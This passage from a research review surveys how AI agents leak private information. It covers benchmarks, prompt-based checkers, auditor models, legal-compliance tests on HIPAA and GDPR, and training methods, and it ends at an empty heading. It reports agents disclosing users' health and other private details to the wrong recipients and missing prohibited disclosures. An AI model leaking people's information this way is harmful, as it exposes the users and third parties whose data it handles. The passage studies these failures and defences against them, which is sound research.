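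Staab and colleagues then built a benchmark of 986 sequences of about six tasks each. Depending on the model, agents completed 68.1% to 89.5% of single steps without a privacy failure, but only 13.0% to 52.9% of whole sequences. This drop is roughly what we would expect if steps succeeded independently, since an agent with a 0.895 probability of success at each step would complete six in a row with probability 0.895⁶ ≈ 0.51. An agent that seems fairly careful on one email may therefore still leak something over a day.

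### Making the agent ask first

In *Privacy in Action*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) investigated why models leak information even when they can judge that sharing it is wrong. They reran PrivacyLens with GPT-4o and an instruction to respect privacy. The model judged 98.0% of the information flows correctly but still leaked in 33.1% of cases. The reasoning it wrote before each leak rarely mentioned privacy and was mostly about finishing the task.

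Their remedy is PrivacyChecker, the module described earlier, which requires no retraining. It adds questions to the prompt that make the model list the information flows in a task and approve or reject each one before writing anything. The model must then leave out or generalise whatever it rejected.

| Model | Leak rate with a privacy instruction | Leak rate with PrivacyChecker | Change in helpfulness (0–3 scale) |
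|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.1% | 8.3% | 2.69 to 2.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.1% | 7.3% | 2.58 to 2.35 |
| o1 | 27.2% | 11.6% | 2.69 to 2.63 |
| Qwen3-14B, without reasoning | 37.5% | 15.9% | 2.65 to 2.49 |

Models leak less when they write down their judgements, especially weaker models. When Qwen3-14B had to judge the flows without writing its judgements down, its leak rate rose from 15.9% to 30.6%. The questions help less on more complicated tasks. With OpenAI's o3 in a live system of two agents, PrivacyChecker cut leaks from 24.3% to 6.7% when the tasks involved two tools. With three tools, it cut them only from 28.6% to 16.7%, often because the model missed a flow or described it ambiguously.

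*AgentPrivArena* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) found a similar pattern with newer models. It ran 389 of the PrivacyLens scenarios on working email, chat and calendar services. Five models leaked information in 46.8% of cases on average, and in 43.0% when given a general privacy instruction. Wang and Zhang then added an auditor, a separate language model call that lists the information flows and can block an outgoing message or make it less specific. Leaks fell to 17.8% when the auditor used contextual integrity as its criterion.

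GPT-5.4 was the auditor in all these runs, so the other four models may have benefited from its better judgement. But GPT-5.4's own leak rate also fell, from 33.4% to 17.3%, when it audited itself. Wang and Zhang can't yet say how much of the gain came from listing the flows, from the power to block a message, or from a second model call.

### Ignorance or failure to apply?

An agent may leak private information because it has the wrong norm or because it fails to apply the right one. Only the first is a learning problem. For familiar norms, most of the evidence suggests that agents have the right norm but fail to apply it.

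*Privacy in Action* allows a rough estimate of how many leaks come from wrong judgments about what is acceptable to share. DeepSeek-R1 leaked information in about 178 of the 493 cases without PrivacyChecker and in 36 with it. Wang, Yu and colleagues examined all 36. The model had wrongly judged the flow acceptable in 18, judged it correctly but leaked anyway in 11, and overlooked it in 3. The other 4 came from unreliable scoring. On these figures, wrong judgments account for about a tenth of the original 178 leaks.

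That share is probably too low, because PrivacyChecker's prompt supplies some privacy norms. It instructs the model to include only what the task strictly requires (data minimisation), and a worked example marks a medical appointment as unsuitable to share with a colleague.

In another experiment, they told the model which information flow was sensitive and ordered it not to share that information. GPT-4o still leaked it in 4.3% of cases and Qwen3-14B in 9.8%, so not knowing the norm can't explain these leaks.

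Goel and Gurevych tried a prompt with less normative content. It required the agent to name the recipient and the norms suited to that recipient before writing, but didn't supply the norms. Across three models, the leak rate in attempted scenarios fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, and the share of scenarios in which the models included everything required rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. Stating norms could help this much only if the models had already learned relevant ones.

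Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, looked for norms inside four small open models. A model represents the text it reads as long lists of numbers, called activations. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell appropriate flows from inappropriate ones using the activations alone:

P(appropriate) = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w and b are values fitted to labelled examples, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The probe was trained on artificial scenarios but also worked on ConfAIde's, scoring up to 0.84 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Yet one of the four models, Llama 3.1 8B, disclosed private information in 42.5% of 200 role-plays. Half of them called for sharing, so the rate among the rest may be much higher.

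They conclude that the model has the awareness but fails to act on it. A probe can't establish that by itself, because it may find information the model never uses. Their next experiment is more convincing. When they adjusted the activations along directions that correspond to information type, recipient and transmission principle, leaks in their role-plays fell to 5%.

There is also evidence that models don't know some privacy norms. In AgentCIScope, agents leaked 17.1% of credit-card details and 29.4% of US social security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. If agents were only forgetting to check, the rates should be closer together. Part of the difference may arise because preferences and bookings are closer to what the user asked for. But the pattern also suggests that models have learned something like the previous section's lists of always-sensitive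 items more firmly than norms about who may tell whom. The labels are also less certain here, because they rely on opinions that aren't independent. Guo and colleagues had one language model play three people with different attitudes to privacy, and protected an item only when all three objected to its disclosure.

Even a perfect score on PrivacyLens would show only that a model can recognise norms people already hold. Annotators had to agree on each of the 493 information flows, so the dataset excludes cases where the norms are unsettled, such as a delivery robot's request for a live feed from the seller's door camera. The dataset has also been public since 2024, so newer models may have been trained on its answers.

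## Can agents learn privacy law from legal texts?

Privacy law seems like the easiest privacy standard for an agent to learn, because legislatures publish the text and courts apply it to real disputes, which gives the agent answers to check against. Models can learn to apply a statute fairly well, but they often approve disclosures it prohibits. In the four best-known projects, no model works out a legal rule on its own.

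### Why statutes are hard to learn from

Most of this research uses HIPAA. Its Privacy Rule bars "covered entities", such as health insurers and most clinics, from disclosing health information unless a provision allows it. *GoldCoin* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2024) counts 691 provisions. Of these, 269 permit a flow of information and 40 forbid one, but 555 set a requirement and 112 make an exception (one provision can do several of these). The provisions also refer to one another. A reader applying the provision that allows disclosure with a patient's authorisation, for example, must check a second provision for prohibitions and a third for what makes an authorisation valid.

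Some legal terms require judgement. A hospital worker may pass patient records to a health authority if the worker believes "in good faith" that the hospital is endangering people, and a model can't determine good faith by looking up a definition. *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) explains that data are personal under the GDPR if someone could reasonably link them to an individual. Authorities differ on what that allows. *Parajudica* (2025) gives the example of publishing k-anonymised data, in which every record looks the same as at least k − 1 others. The European Medicines Agency's policy conditionally accepts this when k is at least 12, while the Italian data protection authority's interpretation prohibits it at any k. An agent couldn't determine from the GDPR's text alone which interpretation to follow.

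### Invented cases and a searchable statute

Few court rulings on HIPAA are public, so Fan and colleagues created fictional training cases. They selected the 309 provisions that permit or forbid a flow of information and had GPT-4 write stories based on them. In one story, a clinic's administrator sells a patient's records to a drug company. The researchers filtered out stories that lacked a key parameter, such as the sender or recipient, or whose verdict didn't match the provision, and kept one story per provision. They then fine-tuned four small open models to list each flow's parameters, cite the relevant provision and give a verdict.

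The test used 107 real US court cases, 87 with a permitted information flow and 20 with a prohibited one. Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 56.1% to 79.4%, and Mistral 7B's from 50.5% to 75.7%. Training on the statute's text alone worked much worse. It raised accuracy by about 3 points for two models and lowered it by 7 and 13 points for the other two.

Despite these gains, all four trained models and GPT-4 (78.5%) scored lower than a model that always answered "permitted", which would get 87 of 107 cases right (81.3%). The models were also weak at finding the relevant law. Llama 2 13B gave the right verdict in 82 cases but found the right provision in only 57, so at least 25 of its correct verdicts lacked the right legal basis.

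*Privacy Checklist* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2024) reorganised the text of HIPAA instead of training the models. A program split the statute into a tree with 1,673 end points and recorded 761 cross-references. GPT-4 labelled the provisions that permit or forbid a flow of information, extracted their parameters, and marked each cross-reference as a support or an exception. Two of the researchers and a law student corrected the labelled provisions. The checklist also includes a graph of 296 roles, because a search for "surgeon" won't find a rule about "covered entities" unless the two terms are linked.

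In the most accurate version, the model restates a case in legal terms, a keyword search retrieves provisions, and the model then decides whether they allow the information flow. On the 107 HIPAA cases and 107 unrelated ones, this method raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 77.6% to 87.9%, and GPT-4 Turbo's from 86.9% to 89.7%. Real cases involve 4.64 provisions on average, compared with 1.09 for GoldCoin's invented cases, so following cross-references between provisions matters.

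### More laws, and rewards for the right verdict

In *PrivaCI-Bench*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) extended the test to about 6,350 cases. They reused the HIPAA cases and added 2,462 real European cases of GDPR violations, 675 examples of what the GDPR permits, and 70 cases from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The EU AI Act was too new to have any cases, so they listed 3,000 possible paths through an online compliance questionnaire and had GPT-4o write a story for each. The tested model reads a case and answers "permitted", "prohibited" or "not applicable".

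With a plain prompt, DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.7% on the GDPR, 89.3% on HIPAA, 72.9% on the AI Act and 65.2% on the ACLU cases. The GDPR score is weak evidence of legal skill because always answering "prohibited" would score 78.5%. The prohibited examples come from enforcement records, while the permitted ones come from company privacy policies and invented vignettes, so a model could partly tell them apart by the kind of text. Li and colleagues note that models are unlikely to have seen the AI Act stories before, which suggests that memory may account for some of the higher scores on older laws.

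Much of the difficulty is finding the right provision. A simple search of the GDPR lowered Mistral 7B's accuracy from 72.3% to 43.4%. Supplying the correct parameters and the applicable provisions consistently improved accuracy.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Context Reasoner*, used four-fifths of these cases for training. DeepSeek-R1 wrote out its reasoning for each case, a checking program kept the answers that passed, and a 7-billion-parameter model learned to imitate them. Reinforcement learning followed, in which the model tries many answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward. For a case s and an answer a, the reward was

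R(s, a) = 1 if the verdict in a matches the label of s, and 0 otherwise.

The main result is a 17.64-point gain in average accuracy across the three laws, from 70.65% to 88.29%. Most of the gain came before reinforcement learning. General training in reasoning had already raised the average to 79.71%, and DeepSeek-R1's examples raised it to 87.36%. Reinforcement learning added the last 0.93 points, or about four more correct verdicts in a test set of roughly 1,270 cases.

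### The error on prohibited cases

The models' most serious weakness is that they miss prohibited flows, and average accuracy hides this. The table shows how many of the real HIPAA cases each model judged correctly before and after it received help. The first four rows are from Fan and colleagues, and the last is from the test of Privacy Checklist, in which the model could also answer "not applicable".

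| Model and method | Permitted cases correct, of 87 | Prohibited cases correct, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| MPT 7B, GoldCoin | 42 → 64 | 8 → 10 |
| Llama 2 7B, GoldCoin | 52 → 80 | 8 → 5 |
| Mistral 7B, GoldCoin | 36 → 68 | 18 → 13 |
| Llama 2 13B, GoldCoin | 59 → 72 | 11 → 10 |
| Llama 3 8B, Privacy Checklist | 64 → 74 | 11 → 9 |

All five models got better at recognising permitted flows, but four of them caught fewer prohibited ones. For an agent that handles medical records, missing a prohibited flow is more dangerous than flagging a permitted one.

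To find the cause, Li and colleagues read 60 of GPT-4's answers to prohibited cases and found that the model tended to treat a legal condition as met when the case didn't mention it. Suppose a clinic emails a patient's blood-test results to her employer, who wants them to plan shifts. The search retrieves the provision on authorisations, which has three main conditions.

| Condition | What the case contains | Correct reading | Reading with the error |
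|---|---|---|---|
| The sender is a covered entity | A clinic | Met | Met |
| The ban on using genetic information for underwriting doesn't apply | Blood tests, for planning shifts | Met | Met |
| The patient gave a valid authorisation | Nothing | Not shown | Met |
| **Verdict** | | **Prohibited** | **Permitted** |

HIPAA prohibits disclosure by default, so the clinic must not email the results unless it has evidence of an authorisation or another provision allows the email. The model instead treats the authorisation as given.

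The structure of the statute probably makes this worse. Privacy Checklist contains 231 provisions that permit a flow and only 32 that forbid one. Many flows are illegal because no provision permits them, so a search can't find a prohibition that matches. It returns the permissions most similar to the case, and the model has to determine that none of them covers it.

Newer models still miss prohibited flows. In 2026, Thornton and colleagues tested seven configurations of Claude and GPT models on the same HIPAA cases. The most accurate, GPT-5.4-mini, matched the courts on 87.8% of all 214 cases but permitted 11 of the 20 prohibited disclosures. GPT-4 had also misjudged 11 of the 20 in the GoldCoin test two years earlier. GPT-5.4-mini is a small model and no longer among the newest, so the strongest current models may do better. The result doesn't show whether unstated conditions caused the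 mistakes. Because there were only 20 prohibited cases, a model that caught 9 of them could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from 23% to 68%.

An obvious remedy is to let the model report that a fact is missing. *ContextLens* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) has models answer "yes", "no" or "not sure" for each relevant GDPR article, then combines the answers with fixed rules. For the AI Act, it uses a questionnaire with a "none of the above" option. In one example, a person accepts ChatGPT's terms of use. Most models would call this valid consent, but if the person is under 13 and in the EU, a guardian has to authorise it.

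The models tested found at least one unknown in 98% to 100% of the benchmark cases. Those rates are easy to reach, since a single "not sure" among dozens of questions is enough. Still, if a case omits facts that the law depends on, nobody can derive the verdict from the text alone, and a high benchmark score partly reflects good guessing.

ContextLens raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy on the AI Act from 71.2% to 88.1%, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on the GDPR from 92.0% to 83.1%. In one GDPR case, which the benchmark labeled "permitted", Microsoft had told its users about an update to its privacy policy. Gemini found no mention of consent and couldn't determine whether a contract justified the processing, so ContextLens's rules returned "prohibited". Li and colleagues think the benchmark's label may be wrong.

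When facts are missing, an agent must choose whether to allow or deny by default, as it must with unlisted flows, and models can err in both directions. *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* (2026) compared how a model and people judged online shops' privacy policies against a data-protection law. The model was stricter than the people in 40 cases and more permissive in 20. Before sending anything, an agent can ask whether the patient signed an authorisation, an option these tests don't offer.

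### Applying, predicting and inferring

"Learning the law" covers several skills. Privacy Checklist has a model apply a law that people have already chosen and organised. GoldCoin also teaches application, since every training story comes with its legal provision. Context Reasoner mainly trains a model to predict verdicts, because the reward depends only on whether the verdict matches the label. The model can earn that reward through sound legal reasoning or through any pattern that correlates with the right answer.

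To infer a rule, a model would have to read decided cases without the statute and work out the principle behind them. Only this skill comes close to autonomous learning, because the others start from a rule or label that the model can take as given.

In a side experiment, Hu and colleagues skipped DeepSeek-R1's examples and trained a model with the reward alone. Its accuracy on the AI Act cases rose by about 20 points, so it must have picked up some regularity from the verdicts. But those cases all came from one questionnaire, and the model may have learned how that questionnaire sorts cases. The model also didn't produce a rule that a lawyer could read and compare with the Act.

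A proper test would hide the statute, have the model state a rule based on some court rulings, and check that rule against the remaining rulings and the hidden text. HIPAA would be a poor choice because its text has been public for decades and models have almost certainly trained on it. A newly passed or invented law would work better. Even then, courts would have supplied the rulings, so the model would be inferring a human standard.

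### When the law is silent or has changed

A model trained on past law has no answer to copy when the law hasn't settled a question. HIPAA lets a hospital treat records as anonymous if it removes 18 kinds of identifier and has no "actual knowledge" that the remaining information could identify someone. A hospital might train a model on such records, and the model might later reproduce details that point to one patient. According to *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models*, it is legally uncertain how the actual-knowledge condition applies to leaks through a model. Courts may eventually settle this by extending older principles, but until they do, a confident answer from an agent would be a guess.

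Often the law doesn't cover the situation. Emma's assistant found her fertility appointments while reporting her sick. It isn't a covered entity under HIPAA, so HIPAA wouldn't stop it from telling her manager about them. A model trained on HIPAA could correctly answer "not applicable", but an agent that took this as permission to tell her manager would violate her privacy.

Laws also change after training. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, report that the EU has delayed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The Council of the EU gave the delay final approval in June 2026, so a model trained before then may give the old dates. A searchable statute is easier to correct than a trained model because people can replace the outdated provisions. But Privacy Checklist still needed expert corrections,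 and ContextLens needs legal experts to supervise the preparation of each new law.

Updating the text won't help if the law was written for a different kind of system. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act assumes systems with clear boundaries and fairly stable risks, whereas agents act on their own and adapt. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but most of its substantive obligations apply only to high-risk systems, and many agents may not qualify as high-risk. The researchers conclude that the Act doesn't adequately protect contextual integrity when one agent works across someone's personal and professional life. Learning the whole Act therefore might not teach an agent whether to mention a user's illness to a colleague.

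Companies' privacy policies can fill some of these gaps, and an agent could learn those too. In *AudAgent*, Zheng, Chen and Hu built a tool that turns an agent's stated privacy policy into a formal model and checks the agent's data flows against that model while the agent runs. They found that many policies have no explicit safeguards for highly sensitive data such as US social security numbers, although misusing these numbers is illegal. Many agents, including some that run on Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, didn't refuse to process the numbers through third-party tools. AudAgent blocks such operations even when the agent's policy would allow them, but only because its developers added that rule themselves.

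## Can training teach privacy norms without a list of rules?

Laws and privacy policies don't cover many everyday disclosures, so researchers have also tried training models on examples of good and bad disclosure, without a list of rules. The trained models usually leak less private information, and some of the improvement carries over to situations unlike those in training. But every method needs a standard for judging which disclosures are better, and so far that standard has come from people or from a language model that people chose.

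### Three ways to train a model

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns by imitating examples. A trainer supplies a request, such as Emma's request to tell her manager that she is sick, and a finished email that leaves out her fertility appointments. A program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the model more likely to write that email.

Preference training uses two emails, one better than the other. The adjustment makes the better email more likely relative to the worse one.

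In reinforcement learning, the model writes the emails itself and a reward function scores them. Two of the four studies below use a version called group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), and a third uses a close relative. The model writes a group of answers to the same request. An answer i with reward r_i then gets an "advantage":

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

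If four emails receive rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.35, so the advantages are about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the first email more likely and the last one less likely, and has little effect on the other two. A separate penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

If all four emails reveal the appointments and earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. GRPO can therefore only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows sometimes.

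None of these methods requires a written rule. But someone or something has to write the example email, pick the better of two emails, or define the reward, and that choice determines which norm the model learns.

### Scenarios written by a language model

Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, used GPT-4 to write all their training examples. Lan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, a dissertation that includes the study, explains how. A program first drew a random combination of a setting such as email, one of ten domains such as health care or friendship, and one of three transmission principles:

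- **Confidentiality:** leave out information unrelated to the task or the relationship.
- **Proportionality:** share no more than the task needs.
- **Consent:** share only what the subject knows about and agrees to.

GPT-4 wrote a task for each combination, along with types of information that the task required and types that the principle restricted. It then generated names, details and a conversation, and picked keywords for checking whether an answer contained each item. This produced 729 scenarios, 590 of them for training.

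The model in training sees the required and restricted facts mixed together, without labels. It has to reason about them in writing before it completes the task. If A is the set of required keywords and D the set of restricted ones, the reward is

R = (share of A that appears in the answer) − (share of D that appears in the answer)

or −1 if the answer ignores the required format. Suppose a scenario has four required keywords and two restricted ones. An answer with all four required keywords and one restricted one earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. An answer with three required keywords and no restricted ones earns 0.75.

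Training does use these keyword lists, but the model receives only its score, never the lists themselves. Because the lists change with every scenario, the model has to find some regularity that holds across them. This is more like inferring a norm than applying a statute, although the norm is GPT-4's judgment of what is appropriate.

The training worked well on similar scenarios. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the share of test answers that included everything required and nothing restricted rose from 29.7% to 48.4%. A model twice its size scored 37.5% without this training.

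The improvement also carried over to PrivacyLens, where the agent has to handle long records of tool use. Training lowered the leak rate among Qwen2.5-7B's helpful answers from 52.4% to 33.9% and barely changed its helpfulness. Prompting the untrained model to reason about contextual integrity lowered the rate only to 45.7%. But Llama 3.1 8B leaked in about 18% of all cases both before and after training.

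A few hundred examples is very little data for teaching social norms from scratch. The training more likely taught the models to apply norms they had already learned, which fits the earlier evidence that agents often recognize a familiar norm but fail to act on it.

The keywords are the weak point. *PrivacyAlign* found that the reward contradicts itself in 37 of the 729 scenarios. In a hotel booking scenario, for example, "250 attendees" is both a required detail about the participants and a restricted detail from the preparation notes. Paraphrase is a bigger problem. If "fertility" is a restricted keyword, the model isn't penalized for an email telling Emma's manager that she is trying for a baby. Lan acknowledges that the reward is coarse, but values it for being simple and easy to audit.

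### Preferences among agents' answers

*PrivAct* gets its training data from three agents that work in sequence. A generator drafts a message, a verifier criticises how the draft handles privacy, and a refiner rewrites the draft. Each agent produces four outputs for each input, so one request leads to 4 drafts, 16 critiques and 64 final messages.

A language model then scores the final messages. Each critique gets the average score of the four rewrites that followed it, and each draft gets the average score of its critiques. Critiques can therefore be scored even though the recipient never sees them. A program pairs high-scoring outputs with low-scoring ones, and preference training teaches the verifier and the refiner to favour the higher-scoring output in each pair.

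The score combines L, the share of sensitive items that a message reveals, with H, its helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. In one of the settings that the study tried, the formula is

R = 0.3 + 0.7H² if L = 0

R = −min(√L + H², 1) if L > 0

A message that reveals nothing and is moderately helpful (H = 0.5) scores 0.475. If it reveals one of four sensitive items, it scores −(0.5 + 0.25) = −0.75. A useless message with the same leak scores −0.5, so when two messages leak the same information, the more helpful one scores lower. The researchers, not the three agents, chose this strict view of privacy, and they designed the formula so that an agent couldn't gain helpfulness by leaking a little.

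The agents didn't decide what was sensitive either. The items labeled sensitive come from PrivacyLens, as do the 394 training cases and 99 test cases. According to *PrivacyAlign*, an early-2024 model picked out those items and often included information the user had asked the agent to send. In one case, the user wants to give a fertility clinic the details it needs for a consultation, and the items labeled sensitive include her available dates and her questions for the doctor.

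With Mistral 7B as the underlying model, training lowered the leak rate from 20.0% to 11.4% and slightly raised helpfulness. The 12.32-point reduction that *PrivAct* reports compares the trained system with 1-2-3 Check, another three-agent defence, which leaked more than the untrained system did.

A Mistral model also judged those answers. When GPT-4o judged them instead, leaks still fell, from 28.8% to 21.0%, but average helpfulness dropped from 0.71 to 0.47. Other settings of the formula reduced helpfulness less. Results on ConfAIde were mixed. When the third party in a story might learn a secret, the error rate of Mistral 7B's trained verifier fell from 95.4% to 80.0%, while Qwen3-4B's rose from 72.0% to 74.4%.

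### Human annotation

GPT-4 wrote Lan's keyword lists, and another language model extracted PrivAct's sensitive items. *PrivacyAlign* collected human judgments instead. Three language models invented scenarios and wrote different answers to each. The researchers kept 1,350 pairs of answers in which all three models agreed that at least one answer leaked something. Then 599 people made 3,516 annotations. Each annotator read the story, the user's instruction and both answers, marked any leaks and omissions, chose the better answer and explained the choice.

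In one scenario, an aid worker tells her agent to send a logistics officer a list of the households that need extra rations, with their family sizes and registration numbers. One answer sends only that information, while the other adds children's malnutrition measurements and a mother's symptoms. All three annotators preferred the shorter answer, and one explained that the longer one exposed health information.

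Two annotators agreed 78.4% of the time on whether an answer leaked information, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.56. Kappa was only 0.12 on whether an answer omitted something important, partly because omissions were rare. Annotators also didn't see the agent's full records, so they had to judge omissions mostly by comparing the two answers.

The study tested two ways of turning these annotations into a reward. In both, the model writes four answers to a request and a judge compares them in pairs. One judge is an unchanged copy of the model being trained. It assesses the answers using the annotations for that scenario, including people's explanations. The other is a reward model trained beforehand to predict people's labels and preferences. It isn't given any annotations for the scenario it is judging. Very short answers lose points, because a model could otherwise avoid leaks by writing almost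 nothing.

The table shows the share of "clean" answers, which neither leak nor omit anything important. It also includes models that the researchers trained with Lan's keyword reward and scenarios.

| Model | Untrained | Keyword reward | Trained reward model | Judge that reads annotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.9% | 24.1% | 25.8% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3% | 25.7% | 18.4% | 28.1% |
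| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 19.1% | 21.9% | 26.1% | 32.6% |

Training with the judge that read human annotations produced the best result for every model. This judge had an advantage, because the test scenarios came from the same source as its training scenarios and the judges that scored the test also read human annotations. Even so, the best of these small models gave a clean answer less than a third of the time, while GPT-5.5 did so 63.2% of the time without this training.

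The researchers also tried the unchanged copy as a judge without annotations. Its guesses about which answer people preferred were close to chance, and training on its verdicts made the models worse. These models couldn't teach themselves privacy norms from their own judgement, but the same judge became useful once it could read people's annotations of the case. Larger models might do better, but the experiments covered only models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

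On PrivacyLens, which was not used in training, Nemotron's leak rate fell from 49.3% to 38.3% and its helpfulness rose. Qwen3-8B's leak rate fell only from 57.4% to 55.0%, so the benefit outside the original scenarios depended heavily on the model.

### Norms from novels

*Reinforcing privacy reasoning in LLMs via normative simulacra from fiction* (Franchi, Choksi and colleagues, 2026) takes its norms from fiction. The four researchers, among them Helen Nissenbaum, who developed contextual integrity, argue that novels portray whole societies, including who may tell what to whom and what happens to people who break those expectations. A novel shows many social expectations at work together, whereas a made-up test scenario usually isolates one factor.

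They chose ten books in the public domain: *1984*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Middlemarch*, *Bleak House*, *Anna Karenina*, *Les Misérables*, *The Count of Monte Cristo*, *The Age of Innocence*, *The Picture of Dorian Gray* and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. A program cut them into 2,216 overlapping passages. Qwen2.5-72B, an open language model, wrote out its reasoning about each passage and then converted it into structured entries.

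This produced 11,498 norms and 1,241 information flows. Each norm records whom it applies to, what act it concerns, when it applies and how strongly (from "obligatory" to "prohibited"). Each flow has the five parameters of contextual integrity and a verdict of appropriate, inappropriate or ambiguous. The norms refer to roles instead of named characters so that they describe the society rather than one person's situation.

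The verdicts are supposed to follow the norms of the society in the book. In *1984*, a telescreen passing Winston's voice to the Thought Police counts as an appropriate flow because the regime expects surveillance. But the language model didn't always do this. It marked the regime's secret rewriting of old books as inappropriate because it was deceptive, although the regime requires it. Many of the norms also have nothing to do with information. One from *Pride and Prejudice* is that young women in company should time their coughs appropriately. The training data had no human annotation, so nobody corrected such entries by hand.

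Models first learned, through supervised fine-tuning, to read a passage and write out the reasoning and the flows. They then trained with GRPO, using two answers per passage and a six-part reward.

| Part of the reward | Weight | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Normative grounding | 0.50 | Does the answer fit the norms of this book? |
| Context identification | 0.20 | Does the answer name a social context found in the book? |
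| Task clarity | 0.10 | Does the answer follow the format and state its confidence? |
| Coherence | 0.10 | Do the people and information in the answer also appear in the reasoning? |
| Completeness | 0.05 | Does the answer fill in the parameters with specific values? |
| Internal consistency | 0.05 | Do the parts of the answer fit together? |

To score normative grounding, a program finds the three norms from the book that are closest in meaning to the flow. Another language model then judges whether the answer invokes one of those norms (40% of the score), whether those norms govern the flow (40%), and whether the answer's verdict agrees with them (20%). Grounding makes up half the reward, so agreement on the verdict accounts for only 10% of the total. The training mostly rewards finding the relevant norm and describing the flow properly.

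A model could score well on grounding with remarks that suit any society. To prevent this, the judge scores each answer twice, once against the norms of the right book and once against those of a randomly chosen wrong one:

grounding = clamp(correct − λ × wrong, 0, 1)

The clamp turns negative results into 0 and results above 1 into 1, and λ sets how much the wrong book's score counts against the answer. Suppose a passage comes from *Middlemarch* and the wrong book is *Anna Karenina*. With λ = 1, an answer that scores 0.8 for *Middlemarch* and 0.3 for *Anna Karenina* earns 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. A platitude such as "be discreet about private matters" might score 0.8 for both books, so it earns 0.

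The subtraction can also reduce an answer's score to 0 when the answer correctly relies on a norm that two societies share, such as keeping a friend's secret. That probably happens fairly often, because eight of the ten books come from nineteenth-century Europe. With λ = 0.5, the same answer would score 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. Franchi and colleagues tried both values and found similar results on most tests.

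### What the novels taught

The main model, Qwen3.5-9B, improved on some tests but not others. The HIPAA score in the table is an F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.

| Test | Untrained | After supervised training | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether disclosures comply with HIPAA (F1) | 72.4 | 73.3 | 75.3 |
| Correlation with people's privacy expectations in ConfAIde | 0.641 | 0.679 | 0.682 |
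| Leak rate among helpful PrivacyLens answers | 27.1% | 27.4% | 26.7% |
| Choosing how precisely to reveal a photo's location | 63.5% | 60.8% | 60.0% |
| Complete answers on Lan's scenarios | 38.7% | 41.6% | 0.0% |

The model's HIPAA score and the correlation with people's expectations were the highest in the study, even though the model trained on flows between fictional characters. It improved little or not at all on the other measures. Its score of exactly zero on Lan's scenarios may mean that the scoring program couldn't read its answers, but an agent that gave unreadable answers would also be useless.

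It is also unclear whether the norms from the novels caused the HIPAA gain. Franchi and colleagues found that training with the full reward scored 76.1 on HIPAA compliance, while training with a reward that checked only format, completeness and consistency scored 77.1. The test has just 107 cases, so one or two verdicts could account for the gap. On this evidence, learning to write orderly answers helped at least as much as the norms did.

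Supervised training had a more consistent effect across seven models, tending to make them more cautious but not more correct. For example, Qwen3.5-2B's leak rate on ConfAIde fell from 67.4% to 35.9%, but its HIPAA compliance score also fell, from 58.6 to 44.8. Existing ways of reducing leaks often make models worse at their tasks, as *It Takes Two* (Park, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) notes.

The leak figures are unreliable. Franchi and colleagues read 50 randomly chosen PrivacyLens cases and found that in 40% of them the judge had wrongly scored at least one of the three versions of the model. In one case, a person belonged to a programme that gives participants an alternate mailing address to keep their home addresses private. The untrained model revealed that the person was in the programme, but the judge found no leak. The two trained models gave only the alternate address, which is meant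 to be shared, but the judge marked both models' responses as leaks.

Such errors can hide real progress as well as exaggerate it. In another case, someone asked a lawyer about neighbourhood safety. The untrained model and the one with only supervised training both revealed what a client had told the lawyer in confidence, while the model trained with GRPO made only general remarks. The judge found no leak in any of the three answers. A few chosen examples can't show that GRPO helped overall, but they are a good reason not to rely on differences of a point or less.

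### Transferable reasoning or human judgement?

Franchi and colleagues argue that because novels look nothing like the test cases, any improvement must come from reasoning that transfers. They want to teach models the form of normative reasoning without favouring any particular society's values. *PrivacyAlign* argues that people's judgements are part of what defines a privacy violation, so both training and testing must use them. If so, a model could not learn from *Middlemarch* alone what Emma's assistant may tell her manager. It would also need evidence of what people today expect between an employee and a manager.

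These positions are partly compatible. A model might learn from a novel to consider who is speaking, to whom and under what understanding, and still need people to tell it what is acceptable in a modern office. But "must" is too strong for the transfer claim, because orderly answers and caution also raise test scores, and the training increased both.

PrivacyAlign provides some evidence that models can learn regularities in people's privacy judgements from some cases and apply them to others. Its trained reward models correctly predicted people's leak labels for 77% to 82% of answers in scenarios that were not in their training data. However, agents trained with these reward models withheld too much, and a judge that could read people's annotations for the exact case worked better.

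Defining a violation by human judgement has its own problem, because two annotators disagreed on about one leak label in five. *PrivacyAlign* acknowledges that this may reflect legitimate differences in values and not just careless work. Its annotators also all spoke fluent English and don't represent the world's users. If human judgement defines a violation and people disagree, the right label may depend on whose information it is.

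### Harmless training that undoes privacy

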